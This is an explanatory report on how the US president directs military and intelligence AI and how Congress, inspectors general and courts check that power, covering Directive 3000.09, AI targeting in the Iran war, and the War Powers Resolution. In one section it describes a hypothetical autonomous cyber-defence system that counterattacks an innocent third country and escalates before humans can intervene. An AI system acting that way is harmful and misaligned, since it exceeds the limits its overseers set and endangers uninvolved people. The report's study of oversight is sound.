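# Executive control of military and intelligence AI, and its oversight by Congress and the courts

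## Who commands military and intelligence AI, and who checks them

The US armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, draft intelligence reports, nominate targets, plan operations and guide some weapons. The president and the officials under him decide which systems the government builds or buys and how it uses them. Congress can ask about those decisions, restrict them by law or refuse to fund them, and the courts can sometimes rule on whether they are lawful. Outsiders cannot easily judge how well these checks work for AI, because most uses are secret and the most capable systems are recent. Many of the newest systems are frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Private companies usually build these models, which include Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok.

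Executive control of military and intelligence AI is the power of the president and the officials under him to decide what AI to build or buy and what to use it for. President Trump used this power on 5 June 2026, when he signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which is addressed to the secretary of defense, the director of national intelligence and the director of the CIA, among others. A memorandum of this kind needs no vote in Congress. It directs agency heads to end agreements with companies that show a "pattern of conduct" at odds with administration policy, according to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026).

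Oversight is the power of a body outside the executive to learn of, question, limit or stop what the executive does. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for Congress, used this power in a report of 14 October 2026 on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 current AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using the project in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. GAO's finding about staffing is firmer. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office in charge of responsible AI had filled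 three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026. GAO can publish that finding and recommend a remedy, but it cannot require the Pentagon to hire staff.

Some safeguards come from inside the executive and are easy to mistake for oversight. The Cipher Brief, citing news stories from May 2026, reported that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, overruled the Pentagon in its dispute with Anthropic where it affected the National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's revised contract restricts the use of Anthropic's tools on data about American citizens. That restriction may protect people, but the officials who agreed to it could also agree to drop it.

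### What the Constitution gives Congress and the president

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, to raise and support armies, to provide and maintain a navy, and to make rules for the "Government and Regulation of the land and naval Forces". It bars the executive from spending Treasury money that Congress has not appropriated, and it limits any appropriation for the army to two years. Article II gives the president the executive power, makes him commander in chief, and requires him to take care that the laws be faithfully executed. He nominates senior officers and officials but needs the Senate's consent to appoint them.

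Military orders go from the president to the secretary of defense and then to the combatant commanders, four-star officers who each run operations in a region or a field. Central Command (CENTCOM), for example, covers the Middle East. The director of national intelligence coordinates the intelligence agencies, some of which, including the NSA, are also part of the Department of Defense.

Neither Article I nor Article II of the Constitution settles who chooses the military's tools. Congress could invoke its power to make rules for the armed forces, or its power over spending, to ban some uses of AI in targeting. A president who resisted the ban would argue that the commander in chief decides how to find and strike an enemy. The constitutional text supports both arguments, so the outcome tends to depend on what Congress has already said about the matter.

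### Justice Jackson's three categories

The standard way of sorting these conflicts comes from a case about steel. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson joined the majority but also wrote an opinion of his own, which later Courts adopted as their framework. He graded the president's power by what Congress had done:

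1. The president acts with the express or implied authorization of Congress. His power is then at its greatest, since he has his own powers plus whatever Congress can delegate.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president must rely on his own powers, but there is a "zone of twilight" in which he and Congress may both have authority, and Jackson expected events to decide such cases more than abstract theory.
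3. The president acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. His power is at its "lowest ebb": he has his own constitutional powers minus any that Congress has over the subject. He can win only if Congress had no power to stop him.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed laws on when the government could take private property and Truman had followed none of them.

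Congress "has not legislated on the department's use of AI models or their reliability", the Congressional Research Service wrote of the Pentagon in April 2026 in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A lawyer for the president could argue, with some justification, that Congress consents to military AI by funding it. At a Senate hearing on 19 May 2026, Senator Joni Ernst said the Pentagon wanted to raise the budget of its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops and fields uncrewed systems, from $225 million to $55 billion in a year, The Cipher Brief reported. If Congress votes that sum, a president who buys drones with it has its support, but it is much harder to argue that the same vote approves every way of using them.

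Open defiance of Congress by a president over military or intelligence AI is so far hypothetical. It would occur if the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy, banned a use of AI and the president ordered that use anyway.

A judge can use the categories to decide what follows from Congress's position, but not to find out what that position is. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), the Supreme Court acknowledged that presidential acts fall along a spectrum more often than into one of three categories. The difficulty of determining Congress's position arises now with the Autonomous Warfare Command, a proposed four-star headquarters for the military's drones that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 30 September 2026. Vincent (2026) wrote in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant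 command requires authorization by statute. According to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, the president can create the command under an existing law, 10 U.S.C. 161, if he notifies Congress within 60 days, though the Senate would have to confirm its commander.

The disagreement is narrower when the headquarters is considered separately from its powers. Existing law lets the president set up combatant commands, but the National Law Review also says that the special budget and buying powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. In a memo of 30 November that Vincent obtained, the officials in charge of the project planned for the possibility that Congress would not act, writing that the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" in that case. If he does, Congress's inaction will have left him free to grant some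 of the powers himself, and a court would have to decide whether the older statutes allow it.

### Weapons, decision support, intelligence analysis and cyber tools

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. Pentagon policy distinguishes it from a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets a person has selected, as many guided missiles do. The distinction causes problems in practice, and Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the push to put AI into weapons has exposed a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

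An AI decision-support system analyses information, ranks options or suggests actions, while a person makes the formal decision. Gregory Allen, former director of strategy and policy at the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told ABC News how such software has changed (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). In about 2019, he said, a model could count 20 people in drone imagery. A current model can also detect that none of them was there yesterday and that they have weapons nearby, then recommend which aircraft or artillery within range should strike.

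Intelligence analysis uses much the same technology as targeting. The two are hard to separate, because a report that a building houses a headquarters can be used to start a target file. Cyber tools break into computer networks or defend them, and little about these tools is public. Anthropic has listed cyber operations among the national security uses of its models. *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, an account of the GAO report in the Russian newspaper Argumenty i Fakty, mentions a set of AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that US Cyber Command is building with Johns Hopkins University.

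### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012. The version described here is from January 2023; Trump's June memorandum ordered a rewrite, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* noted. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the directive requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons, although it is commonly believed to.

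A 2018 US government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons and between kinds of war. A commander can satisfy the requirement for human "judgment" without controlling each shot, by understanding the weapon and deciding where, when and why to release it, even if the weapon then picks its own targets.

The testing requirements are more concrete. Developers must show that the weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. A weapon that cannot stay within those limits must break off the attack or request further input from the operator. If the way the system operates changes, for instance through machine learning, it must be tested again.

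Covered weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff sign both times, joined by the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". All of these officials work for the president. Congress's role is to receive information. By law, the secretary must tell the defense committees of any change to the directive within 30 days, report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify Congress of waivers.

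The directive excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and any system that is not itself a weapon. The last exclusion is the broadest. A drone that finds and attacks a truck on its own needs testing and senior approval under the directive. But if software picks out the same truck, an officer approves the choice after a few seconds, and a pilot fires a missile at it, then a human has selected the target under the directive, and none of its tests or approvals apply to the software. The law of war and the rules of engagement bind the people in both cases, but decision-support systems, intelligence analysis and cyber tools all fall outside the one policy that Congress has told the Pentagon to report on.

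### AI in Venezuela and Iran

Most of what the public knows about AI in recent US operations concerns decision support. The central system is the Maven Smart System, a platform for data analysis and command that the Pentagon developed with the software company Palantir. A book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson traces its use in targeting back to at least 2019 and the operation that killed the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, and 30 per cent in snowfall, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are old and may not hold for the current system.

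The evidence that the military used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, comes from press reports, beginning with one in The Wall Street Journal in February. The nearest thing to official confirmation came at the May hearing, where, according to The Cipher Brief, Under Secretary of Defense Emil Michael complained that Anthropic had "questioned" the raid and whether the military had used its software inappropriately. He did not describe what Claude did. It could have done anything from summarising documents to helping plan the assault, and the legal questions would depend on its role.

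Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, confirmed that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" in Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran that began in late February 2026. Just Security recounted reports that US forces selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have processed before Maven. In a sworn declaration to a federal court in Mississippi in June, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, credited "MSS (Maven Smart Systems) frontier workflows" with enabling US forces to send more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours, according to *Pentagon reveals Musk's Grok AI used in Iran war* (Gungor, 2026).

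Headlines overstated Grok's role by treating Stanley's statement as one about Grok alone. He attributed "greatly increased operational efficiency" to the government version of Grok, but he tied the 2,000 targets to Maven's workflows, and the Washington Post had reported in March that planners used Claude with Maven for attacks on Iran. No public figure separates one model's share from another's. Stanley also had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because he was arguing against a lawsuit that sought to shut down gas turbines powering xAI's data center. His number works out to about one target every three minutes, day and night. Many teams working in parallel could each have spent far longer on a target, so the rate alone does not show how carefully anyone checked.

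More than 120 House Democrats had written to Hegseth on 12 March to ask what part AI played in selecting targets. They also asked whether it had identified an Iranian girls' school that US forces bombed on the first day of the war, killing more than 150 people. Common Dreams noted in *Pentagon Official Admits Musk AI Tool Grok Was Used to Help Fire* that Stanley's declaration did not identify any of the targets. Nobody has publicly attributed the school strike to an AI error. According to Just Security, as of the latest reporting in the summer of 2026, commanders had reportedly bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, and the Pentagon had not publicly completed its investigation. In November, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) disputed the wider claim that Maven has made strikes more accurate or less harmful, finding no evidence for it. A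 rise in deaths after the military adopted AI does not prove that AI caused it, because the number and kind of strikes also changed.

The Congressional Research Service wrote that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using any frontier model within an autonomous weapon. US officials told ABC News that the Army had sent nearly 10,000 AI-powered drones to the Middle East, but "AI-powered" can simply mean that a drone navigates by camera.

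### The committees, inspectors general and courts

The Armed Services Committees of the Senate and the House write the NDAA, question defense officials and receive the reports on autonomous weapons. The Appropriations Committees draft the bills that fund the military and the intelligence agencies, including secret programmes. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence and the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence oversee the intelligence agencies, mostly in closed session. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the House Foreign Affairs Committee handle measures to authorize or end a war.

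Inspectors general investigate from within the executive branch but report to Congress as well as to the head of their agency. The Department of Defense and the CIA each have one, and another covers the intelligence community as a whole. The secretary of defense can bar the department's inspector general from an inquiry into intelligence matters or sensitive operational plans, but must give Congress the reasons.

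Federal district courts hear lawsuits against the government. Anthropic brought two cases against the Pentagon, one in a district court and the other in the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The Supreme Court makes the final decision on how the Constitution divides power between Congress and the president. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court rules in secret on government requests for certain kinds of intelligence surveillance. Courts-martial try members of the armed forces, including any who break the law of war with the help of an AI system.

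## Presidential war powers and the meaning of "hostilities"

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 is the main law Congress uses to try to control when, and for how long, a president can fight without its approval. It has no provisions on AI. It limits a campaign of drone strikes, or a bombing campaign planned with Maven, only if the operation counts as "hostilities", a word Congress never defined. Since 2011 the executive has leaned towards reading the word to cover only operations that put Americans in danger. Uncrewed weapons let the military attack while its own people stay out of range, so under that reading their use could exempt an operation from the Resolution.

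The argument over who may start a war dates to the drafting of the Constitution. An early draft gave Congress the power to "make" war, and James Madison persuaded the convention to change the verb to "declare" so that the president could repel sudden attacks, as Ruhl (2026) recounts in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*. Thomas Jefferson, who sent warships against Tripoli in 1801, told Congress that without its approval he could not go "beyond the line of defense". Since the Korean War, presidents have claimed far more authority to use force without Congress. Congress passed the War Powers Resolution in response to the Vietnam War, over President Nixon's veto.

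### The War Powers Resolution step by step

The president must consult Congress "in every possible instance" before he sends forces into hostilities. After that the law sets a timetable:

1. The trigger is the introduction of US armed forces into hostilities, or into a situation where the circumstances clearly point to imminent involvement in them.
2. Within 48 hours the president must send Congress a written report with his reasons, the legal authority he relies on, and the scope and duration he expects.
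3. He must stop using the forces within 60 days of submitting the report, or of the date it was due if that came earlier. He can continue if Congress has declared war, specifically authorized the operation or extended the deadline, or if it cannot meet because of an attack on the United States.
4. He can take up to 30 more days if he certifies in writing that the safety of the troops requires it while he withdraws them.
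5. At any time, under section 5(c), Congress can direct him to remove the forces by a concurrent resolution, which both chambers pass and which does not go to the president for signature.

A president cannot avoid the 60-day limit by failing to report, but he can make it unclear whether the limit applies. The resolution also requires reports on other events, such as sending combat-equipped troops into a foreign country, and those reports do not start the 60-day clock. Presidents usually avoid specifying which kind of report they are making. Only Gerald Ford, in 1975, expressly reported that he had sent forces into hostilities, and that operation, the rescue of the crew of the merchant ship Mayaguez, was already over.

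In 1980 the Justice Department advised President Carter's administration that Congress could impose the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit, and in 2011 President Obama's lawyers did not challenge it. *Emerging Technology and Presidential War Powers* (Ravert, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it says that no president has accepted the resolution as constitutional. A president who accepts the limit but wants to keep fighting after 60 days has to argue that the fighting is not "hostilities", so much now depends on what that word means.

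### What INS v. Chadha did to the concurrent resolution

In *INS v. Chadha* (1983) the Supreme Court held, by seven votes to two, that the House of Representatives could not overturn the immigration authorities' suspension of a deportation by its own vote, even though the immigration statute gave it that power. The Court reasoned that a vote that changes people's legal rights and duties is legislation, which the Constitution allows only when both chambers pass a text and present it to the president to sign or veto. Weeks later the Court affirmed, without a full opinion, a ruling against a similar power that required votes by both chambers. A concurrent resolution passes both chambers but never goes to the president, so it most likely has no binding force.

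Section 5(c) still has defenders. They argue that the House in Chadha was taking back a power that Congress had delegated, while a president who starts a war on his own has received no such power, so Congress needs no new law to tell him to stop. Senator Tim Kaine, who has led the Democrats' efforts on Iran, put it more bluntly: "The president can't veto the Constitution" (Murray, *Senate GOP tanks new resolution blocking Trump's war in Iran*). The Supreme Court has never ruled on section 5(c) itself. Even a nonbinding resolution could matter in court as evidence of Congress's will. A judge who used Justice Jackson's categories could cite it to put the president's power at its "lowest ebb".

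Congress passed a concurrent war powers resolution for the first time on 23 June 2026, when the Senate voted 50–48 for a House text directing Trump to end hostilities with Iran, DeCamp (2026) reported in *In Historic First, Congress Passes Concurrent War Powers Resolution*. The White House maintained that the War Powers Resolution was unconstitutional and did not bind the president, Khaleej Times reported in *US Senate passes war powers resolution to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026). Trump ignored the vote, Murray wrote.

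To bind the president, Congress can pass a joint resolution, which he can veto like any bill. Trump vetoed one in 2019 that would have ended US support for the Saudi war in Yemen. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators if all of them vote, which is 17 more than supported the June text. A simple majority in Congress can therefore express opposition to a war but cannot stop it by a war powers resolution alone. Thom Tillis, a Republican, voted for a similar measure in September but against the one in November. He told CBS News, in *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, that he opposed the November measure because "it's just a statement from Congress". He said he would use the funding process instead.

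### The Justice Department's test for force without authorization

The 60-day limit applies to a president whose forces are already fighting. Whether he needs a vote before he starts is a separate question, and the executive has its own answer to it. The Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department that gives the executive branch authoritative legal advice, set it out in an opinion of April 2011 on the bombing of Libya. The president can use force without authorization if two conditions hold:

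- The operation serves a sufficiently important national interest.
- The nature, scope and duration that he expects fall short of "war" in the constitutional sense. The office reserved that term for prolonged and substantial engagements, typically ones that expose US personnel to significant risk over a substantial period.

The national interest condition excludes very little. For Libya, the Office of Legal Counsel relied on regional stability and the credibility of the United Nations Security Council, and a president could probably justify almost any operation in similar terms. Whether an operation needs congressional approval therefore depends mostly on its nature, scope and duration.

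The office associated war with prolonged fighting and danger to US personnel. Drones reduce the danger, and faster targeting with AI shortens the time needed to do a given amount of damage. A president's lawyers could argue that a week of drone attacks on several thousand targets was neither prolonged nor dangerous to Americans. They would have more trouble with scope, since the attacks would be among the largest of recent decades. The test doesn't specify how to weigh a short duration against a wide scope, so that judgment is left to lawyers who work for the president.

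### How "hostilities" came to depend on danger to Americans

The House committee that drafted the resolution chose "hostilities" over "armed conflict" because it thought the word was broader. In its 1973 report, the committee said hostilities also included a confrontation in which nobody had yet fired but there was a clear danger of fighting. In 1975, lawyers for the State and Defense departments gave Congress a narrower definition: active exchanges of fire between US and enemy units. An exchange requires two sides, so that definition could already exclude an attack to which nobody could reply.

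The Obama administration went further over Libya. US forces began bombing in March 2011 and soon handed the lead to NATO. They then mostly provided refuelling and surveillance but also carried out some strikes, including with Predator drones. When the 60 days ended in May, Obama neither withdrew US forces nor asked Congress for authorization. In June the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the US role did not amount to hostilities because the mission, the exposure of US troops, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. There had been no American casualties. Lawyers at the Pentagon and in the Office of Legal Counsel reportedly disagreed, but Obama sided with Koh.

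President Trump's administration again argued from the safety of US personnel in 2025, with much less to support the argument. In early September US forces struck a boat in the Caribbean that Trump said was carrying drugs, killing 11 people. By 11 November they had carried out at least 15 more strikes and killed over 60 people. The deadline triggered by Trump's notice to Congress fell on 3 November. That day, Ravert writes, the administration declared that the strikes were not hostilities under the resolution. It reportedly reasoned that most of the strikes were carried out by drones, launched from ships too far away for the boats' crews to hurt any American.

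Only part of Koh's argument about Libya applies to the Caribbean strikes. In Libya the United States was supporting other countries' air forces, while in the Caribbean it did all the killing itself, in a campaign with no announced end. The boats' crews could not fight back, so the exposure of US forces and the risk of escalation were low, but the mission and the means were not limited in Koh's sense. If the press accounts are right, the legal argument rested almost entirely on the safety of the attackers. Those accounts are second-hand, and a full written opinion might contain other grounds.

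### The Iran ceasefire and the 60-day limit

The war against Iran began on 28 February 2026. A report was due by 2 March, so the 60 days ended no later than 1 May. The two sides reached a ceasefire in April, and Hegseth said the deadline therefore did not apply, according to an ABC News headline that ran alongside Lee's report.

This makes some sense, because if the fighting has truly stopped, the president has no use of force left to end, and a law meant to limit wars should not discourage a truce. But the resolution has no provision for stopping the clock. Its trigger also includes imminent involvement in hostilities, which fairly describes a weak truce between forces still within range of each other. On 10 June, *Iran Fighting Intensifies With Congress Divided on War Power Questions* (Caldwell, 2026) described the two countries as exchanging tit-for-tat attacks. In July, Trump formally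 notified Congress that "military action" had restarted, according to *Military action against Iran formally restarted last week, Trump told lawmakers* (CBS News, 2026).

A ceasefire could pause the count or set it back to zero, and the difference is worth working out:

- If the April truce paused the count, at least 30 of the 60 days had already gone. The remaining days would have run out by mid-August.
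- If it set the count back to zero, the renewed fighting in July gave Trump another 60 days, until about mid-September, or mid-October with the 30-day extension.

The operations continued past all of these dates. A president able to restart the count could also fight for years by pausing for a few days every two months.

By November at least one of the president's supporters, Senator Josh Hawley, was making a different argument. He opposed a resolution, arguing that the current operation did not meet the legal definition of hostilities (Hindustan Times, *US Senate Republicans block resolution seeking to end Trump's military operations*, 2026). In the same week Kuwait and Bahrain reported intercepting Iranian attacks, which Tehran said were aimed at US air defences in the region. Earlier that month US forces had struck Iran's Qeshm Island in what Washington called defensive operations (Weiss,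 *Senate rejects measure restricting Trump's authority to launch further Iran strikes*, 2026). Two militaries attacking each other are engaged in hostilities under almost any definition, including the executive's own from 1975, although whether a strike is defensive may affect whether it is lawful.

In a July policy statement, the White House also said that the Constitution gives the president authority to defend the country against the Iranian regime, and that he must be able to act decisively to keep it from getting a nuclear weapon (AP, *House again passes a resolution seeking to halt military action in Iran*). If that authority overrides the resolution, the meaning of "hostilities" no longer matters. Finucane and Bridgeman (2026), two critics of the war, argued in *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One* that Trump had again disregarded the constitutional limits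 on war by defying Congress.

Congress voted on the matter repeatedly, starting with the attempts reported in KIOS's *House rejects measure to constrain Trump's authorities in Iran* (2026). The Senate alone had considered 15 such measures by 19 November. Some of the main votes are below. The two chambers did not always vote on the same text.

| 2026 | House | Senate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 March | failed, 212–219 | failed | KIOS |
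| June | passed | passed, 50–48 | Khaleej Times |
| 23 July | passed, 214–208 | failed, 47–49 | AP |
| September | passed, 220–204 | failed, 49–50 | Hindustan Times; Murray |
| 19 November | no vote | failed, 48–51 | CBS News |

No court has settled the dispute. NIAC Action, an Iranian-American advocacy group, sued Trump on 24 September and asked a federal court in Washington to declare the war unconstitutional, according to Scripps News' *Iranian-American group sues Trump, claiming Iran war is unconstitutional without Congressional approval*. Eight Iranian civilians later joined the suit, and in December the plaintiffs asked for a ruling without a trial, according to Common Dreams' *Iran War Victims Ask Court to Declare Trump Assault Unconstitutional*. They were still waiting for that ruling. Courts have usually dismissed such suits without deciding whether the war was lawful.

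### Does the limit lapse as automation grows?

The worry about AI and war powers can be put as a short argument:

1. The 60-day limit applies only to hostilities.
2. An operation counts as hostilities only if it puts US forces at real risk.
3. AI and uncrewed systems remove that risk.
4. Therefore, the more the military automates, the fewer of its operations the limit covers.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The text ties the limit to hostilities, but imminent involvement in them is enough, so an operation that is safe on its first day can fall under the limit once the enemy prepares to retaliate.

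The main legal dispute is whether hostilities require danger to Americans. The executive can point out that Congress passed the resolution after a war that killed some 58,000 Americans, and that the text refers to introducing "armed forces" into hostilities, which suggests people more than machines. It can add that Congress left "hostilities" undefined and has not corrected the reading Koh gave it in 2011. Ravert summarises the practical argument behind these points, which is that the president is better placed than Congress to act quickly and keep operations secret.

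Critics reply that the resolution's stated purpose is to apply the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president to the decision to fight. American deaths are one reason to want that judgment, but a war also brings retaliation, lasting enmity and expense. The Pentagon put the cost of the Iran war at $48.3 billion as of 13 November, Hindustan Times reported. Critics can also point out that, under the executive's reading, an attack is less likely to count as hostilities the more one-sided it is, so American missiles could destroy a country's whole army without any hostilities having occurred.

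The text and drafting history favor the critics. Koh's own argument does not fully support the stronger reading either, since he relied on four limits together and low exposure was just one of them. The executive has the advantage in practice because no court has rejected its reading and Congress cannot gather the two-thirds majorities needed to overrule it. Ruhl concludes that the resolution now works mainly as a minimal reporting framework.

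Whether automation removes the risk to US forces depends on the enemy. It came close to doing so against the boats in the Caribbean, but not against Iran, despite the Army's thousands of AI-powered drones in the region. In July a House committee chairman read out the names of 18 American service members who had died, and by December the count was at least 23. Most of the war's weapons were not autonomous, so these deaths cannot establish how many Americans would die in a fully uncrewed campaign. But Reuters' *US House votes to curb Trump's Iran war powers* described Iran firing at US bases in neighbouring countries when US forces launched nightly airstrikes in July. Drones also need bases, ships and maintenance crews, and an enemy with long-range missiles can still attack the people who operate them.

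The argument is therefore strongest for campaigns against people too weak to strike back, where the limit may already have lapsed. It is much less convincing for a war with a capable state. The Iran war is also evidence against automation being the main cause of the problem, because the deadline passed without effect while Americans were dying, and the legal excuse was a ceasefire.

### An uncrewed strike campaign

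Suppose a president orders drones, launched from ships, to attack militia camps every day for six months. The militia has rifles and trucks but nothing that can reach the ships. Under the reported reasoning about the boats, the attacks would not count as hostilities even on day 180, so no deadline would ever begin. The answer is less certain under Koh's four limits. US forces face little exposure, but daily strikes for half a year are not obviously a limited use of military means, and the risk of escalation depends on whether the militia has a powerful sponsor. Under the 1973 House committee's view, the first strike would count as hostilities.

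The War Powers Resolution applies in the same way if the drones choose their own targets, because its trigger depends on what the armed forces are doing. In practice, though, a campaign that needs few pilots and analysts can continue with little strain on the force, so the president has less reason to seek public support for it.

Congress could close much of this gap by defining hostilities to include any sustained use of lethal force abroad, whether or not Americans are at risk. The executive would object that this definition covers minor actions, such as shooting down a few hostile drones, and would force repeated, unnecessary votes. Limiting the definition to sustained force partly addresses that objection, but lawyers could then argue over what counts as sustained.

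### An autonomous cyber defence that hits back abroad

Cyber defence needs machine speed more than most military work does. A Pentagon tool called Tutelage inspects about three million packets of data per second on one of the department's networks, which no human team could do. In *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020), University of Virginia law professor Ashley Deeks considered what happens if such systems also counterattack. The NSA reportedly developed, or tried to develop, a system that would detect an attack, stop it and retaliate on its own.

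In a scenario Deeks describes, a foreign state attacks a US network through hijacked computers in a third country. The US defensive system traces the attack to those computers and disables them, including one that helps control air traffic. The third country had no quarrel with the United States, but it now has reason to respond. If its defences are also automated, the two systems may escalate before anyone can intervene, much as trading algorithms have caused sudden stock market crashes. Deeks adds that another state could set off such a clash on purpose.

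Scholars seriously disagree about how likely this is. Some whom Deeks cites note that cyber conflicts have rarely escalated so far, perhaps because a state often lacks a usable way into its opponent's networks when it wants to retaliate. Deeks replies that highly autonomous systems could weaken that restraint by finding ways in faster. They also make it harder for a government to signal its intentions, because it may not know in advance whom its system will hit. Her 2020 article treats fully autonomous offensive systems as speculative. The technical obstacles have shrunk since then, but it remains uncertain whether governments would let a system attack on its own. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, accepted that automated counterattacks might be necessary but wanted human oversight and automatic safety limits on them.

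The counterattack itself probably does not count as hostilities under the executive's reading of the War Powers Resolution, because the operators are at their desks in the United States and nobody is shooting at them. The executive could also call the response self-defence, a kind of force that even strict readers of the Constitution leave to the president. That argument is weaker if the system has hit an innocent country. If that country then prepares to strike US forces, involvement in hostilities is imminent and the duty to report begins, but software will already have made the most important decision, which was to counterattack.

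The duty to consult Congress "in every possible instance" is also of little use once the system is running, because the system responds in seconds, leaving no time to consult anyone. Congress would have to act earlier, when officials decide which networks the system may enter and what damage it may do. Deeks makes a similar recommendation, that legislatures build technical expertise and consider laws limiting how the executive develops and uses autonomous cyber tools.

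### AI target selection for crewed aircraft

If software nominates targets, officers approve them and pilots fly the missions against a country with working air defences, the pilots are in danger. The operation therefore counts as hostilities on every reading of the term, and the 60-day limit applies regardless of how the targets were chosen. AI changes how much force the president can use before the law requires anything of him.

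The Pentagon's figure for the Iran campaign is 2,000 targets in 96 hours. If those were the first 96 hours of the war and the pace was even, US forces had attacked about 1,000 targets before a report to Congress was due at 48 hours. At the same pace, they would attack 30,000 in 60 days. No military could easily sustain that, but a president may not need 60 days. The 2025 US campaign against the Houthis in Yemen lasted about seven weeks and ended before the 60-day deadline.

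The 48-hour report that the War Powers Resolution requires need not mention AI. The president must explain why he sent the forces, on what authority, and how long and extensive he expects the fighting to be, but not how the military finds its targets or how long anyone spends checking them. The resolution also requires him to provide other information that Congress requests. House Democrats sent Hegseth a letter about AI targeting in March, but because it came from a minority of one chamber, the president's lawyers could argue that it was not a request from Congress.

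## Can Congress forbid a military use of AI?

The War Powers Resolution limits how long a president can keep the armed forces fighting without Congress's approval, but it doesn't restrict the weapons or technology they use. To stop them from using AI in a particular way, Congress would have to pass an ordinary law, which the president could veto. Even if the law took effect, the president could claim it was void because the Constitution leaves the decision to him alone.

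### Preclusive power

A preclusive power is a presidential power that Congress may not limit by statute. The clearest example is the pardon. Congress cannot bar the president from pardoning tax evaders. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the power to recognize foreign governments is also preclusive. Congress had told the State Department to record "Israel" as the birthplace of any citizen born in Jerusalem who asked for it. The Court struck that provision down because it forced the president to contradict his own position on who had sovereignty over the city.

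Much of what the president does with military AI may rest on a weaker authority that Congress can override. Where no statute covers a subject, he can often act on his own, but he has to stop if Congress forbids it. Suppose he orders military planners in the Pacific to draft strike plans with a frontier AI model, and Congress then bans the practice. The planners must stop using the model unless the president's power over planning tools is preclusive, which would make the ban void.

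Until Congress legislates, nobody can tell whether the president's power to choose weapons and tactics is preclusive, meaning that Congress cannot restrict it, or exists only while no statute limits it. The president's lawyers can list many occasions on which presidents made these choices without asking Congress, but the list proves little if no statute prohibited them. A ban would move the dispute into Justice Jackson's third category, in which the president acts against the will of Congress, and the president would then have to show that his power is preclusive.

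### The case for leaving weapons and tactics to the president

The Continental Congress ran much of the Revolutionary War through committees, but the framers of the Constitution wanted one person to direct the armed forces. In *Fleming v. Page* (1850) the Supreme Court wrote that the president may employ the armed forces "in the manner he may deem most effectual". Chief Justice Salmon Chase wrote in *Ex parte Milligan* (1866) that Congress may pass any law essential to fighting a war, except one that interferes with "the command of the forces and the conduct of campaigns".

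A lawyer for the president would say that choosing how to find and strike a target is part of conducting a campaign. A captain whose ship faces 200 incoming drones has seconds to decide whether to let a defensive system fire by itself, and Congress cannot foresee that attack or amend a law in time to meet it. If Congress can forbid the software, it is hard to see why it could not also forbid night raids, or require a general to send infantry when he would rather send bombers.

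Justice Department lawyers took this reasoning furthest in August 2002. They advised that Congress could not regulate the interrogation of captured enemies, just as it could not dictate tactics on the battlefield. The department withdrew the opinion two years later and eventually rejected the claim.

### Congress's power to make rules for the forces

A law requiring soldiers to make certain checks before they fire appears to be one of the rules for the armed forces that Article I lets Congress make. Congress also decides whether the country has an army and what that army owns, although the president commands it.

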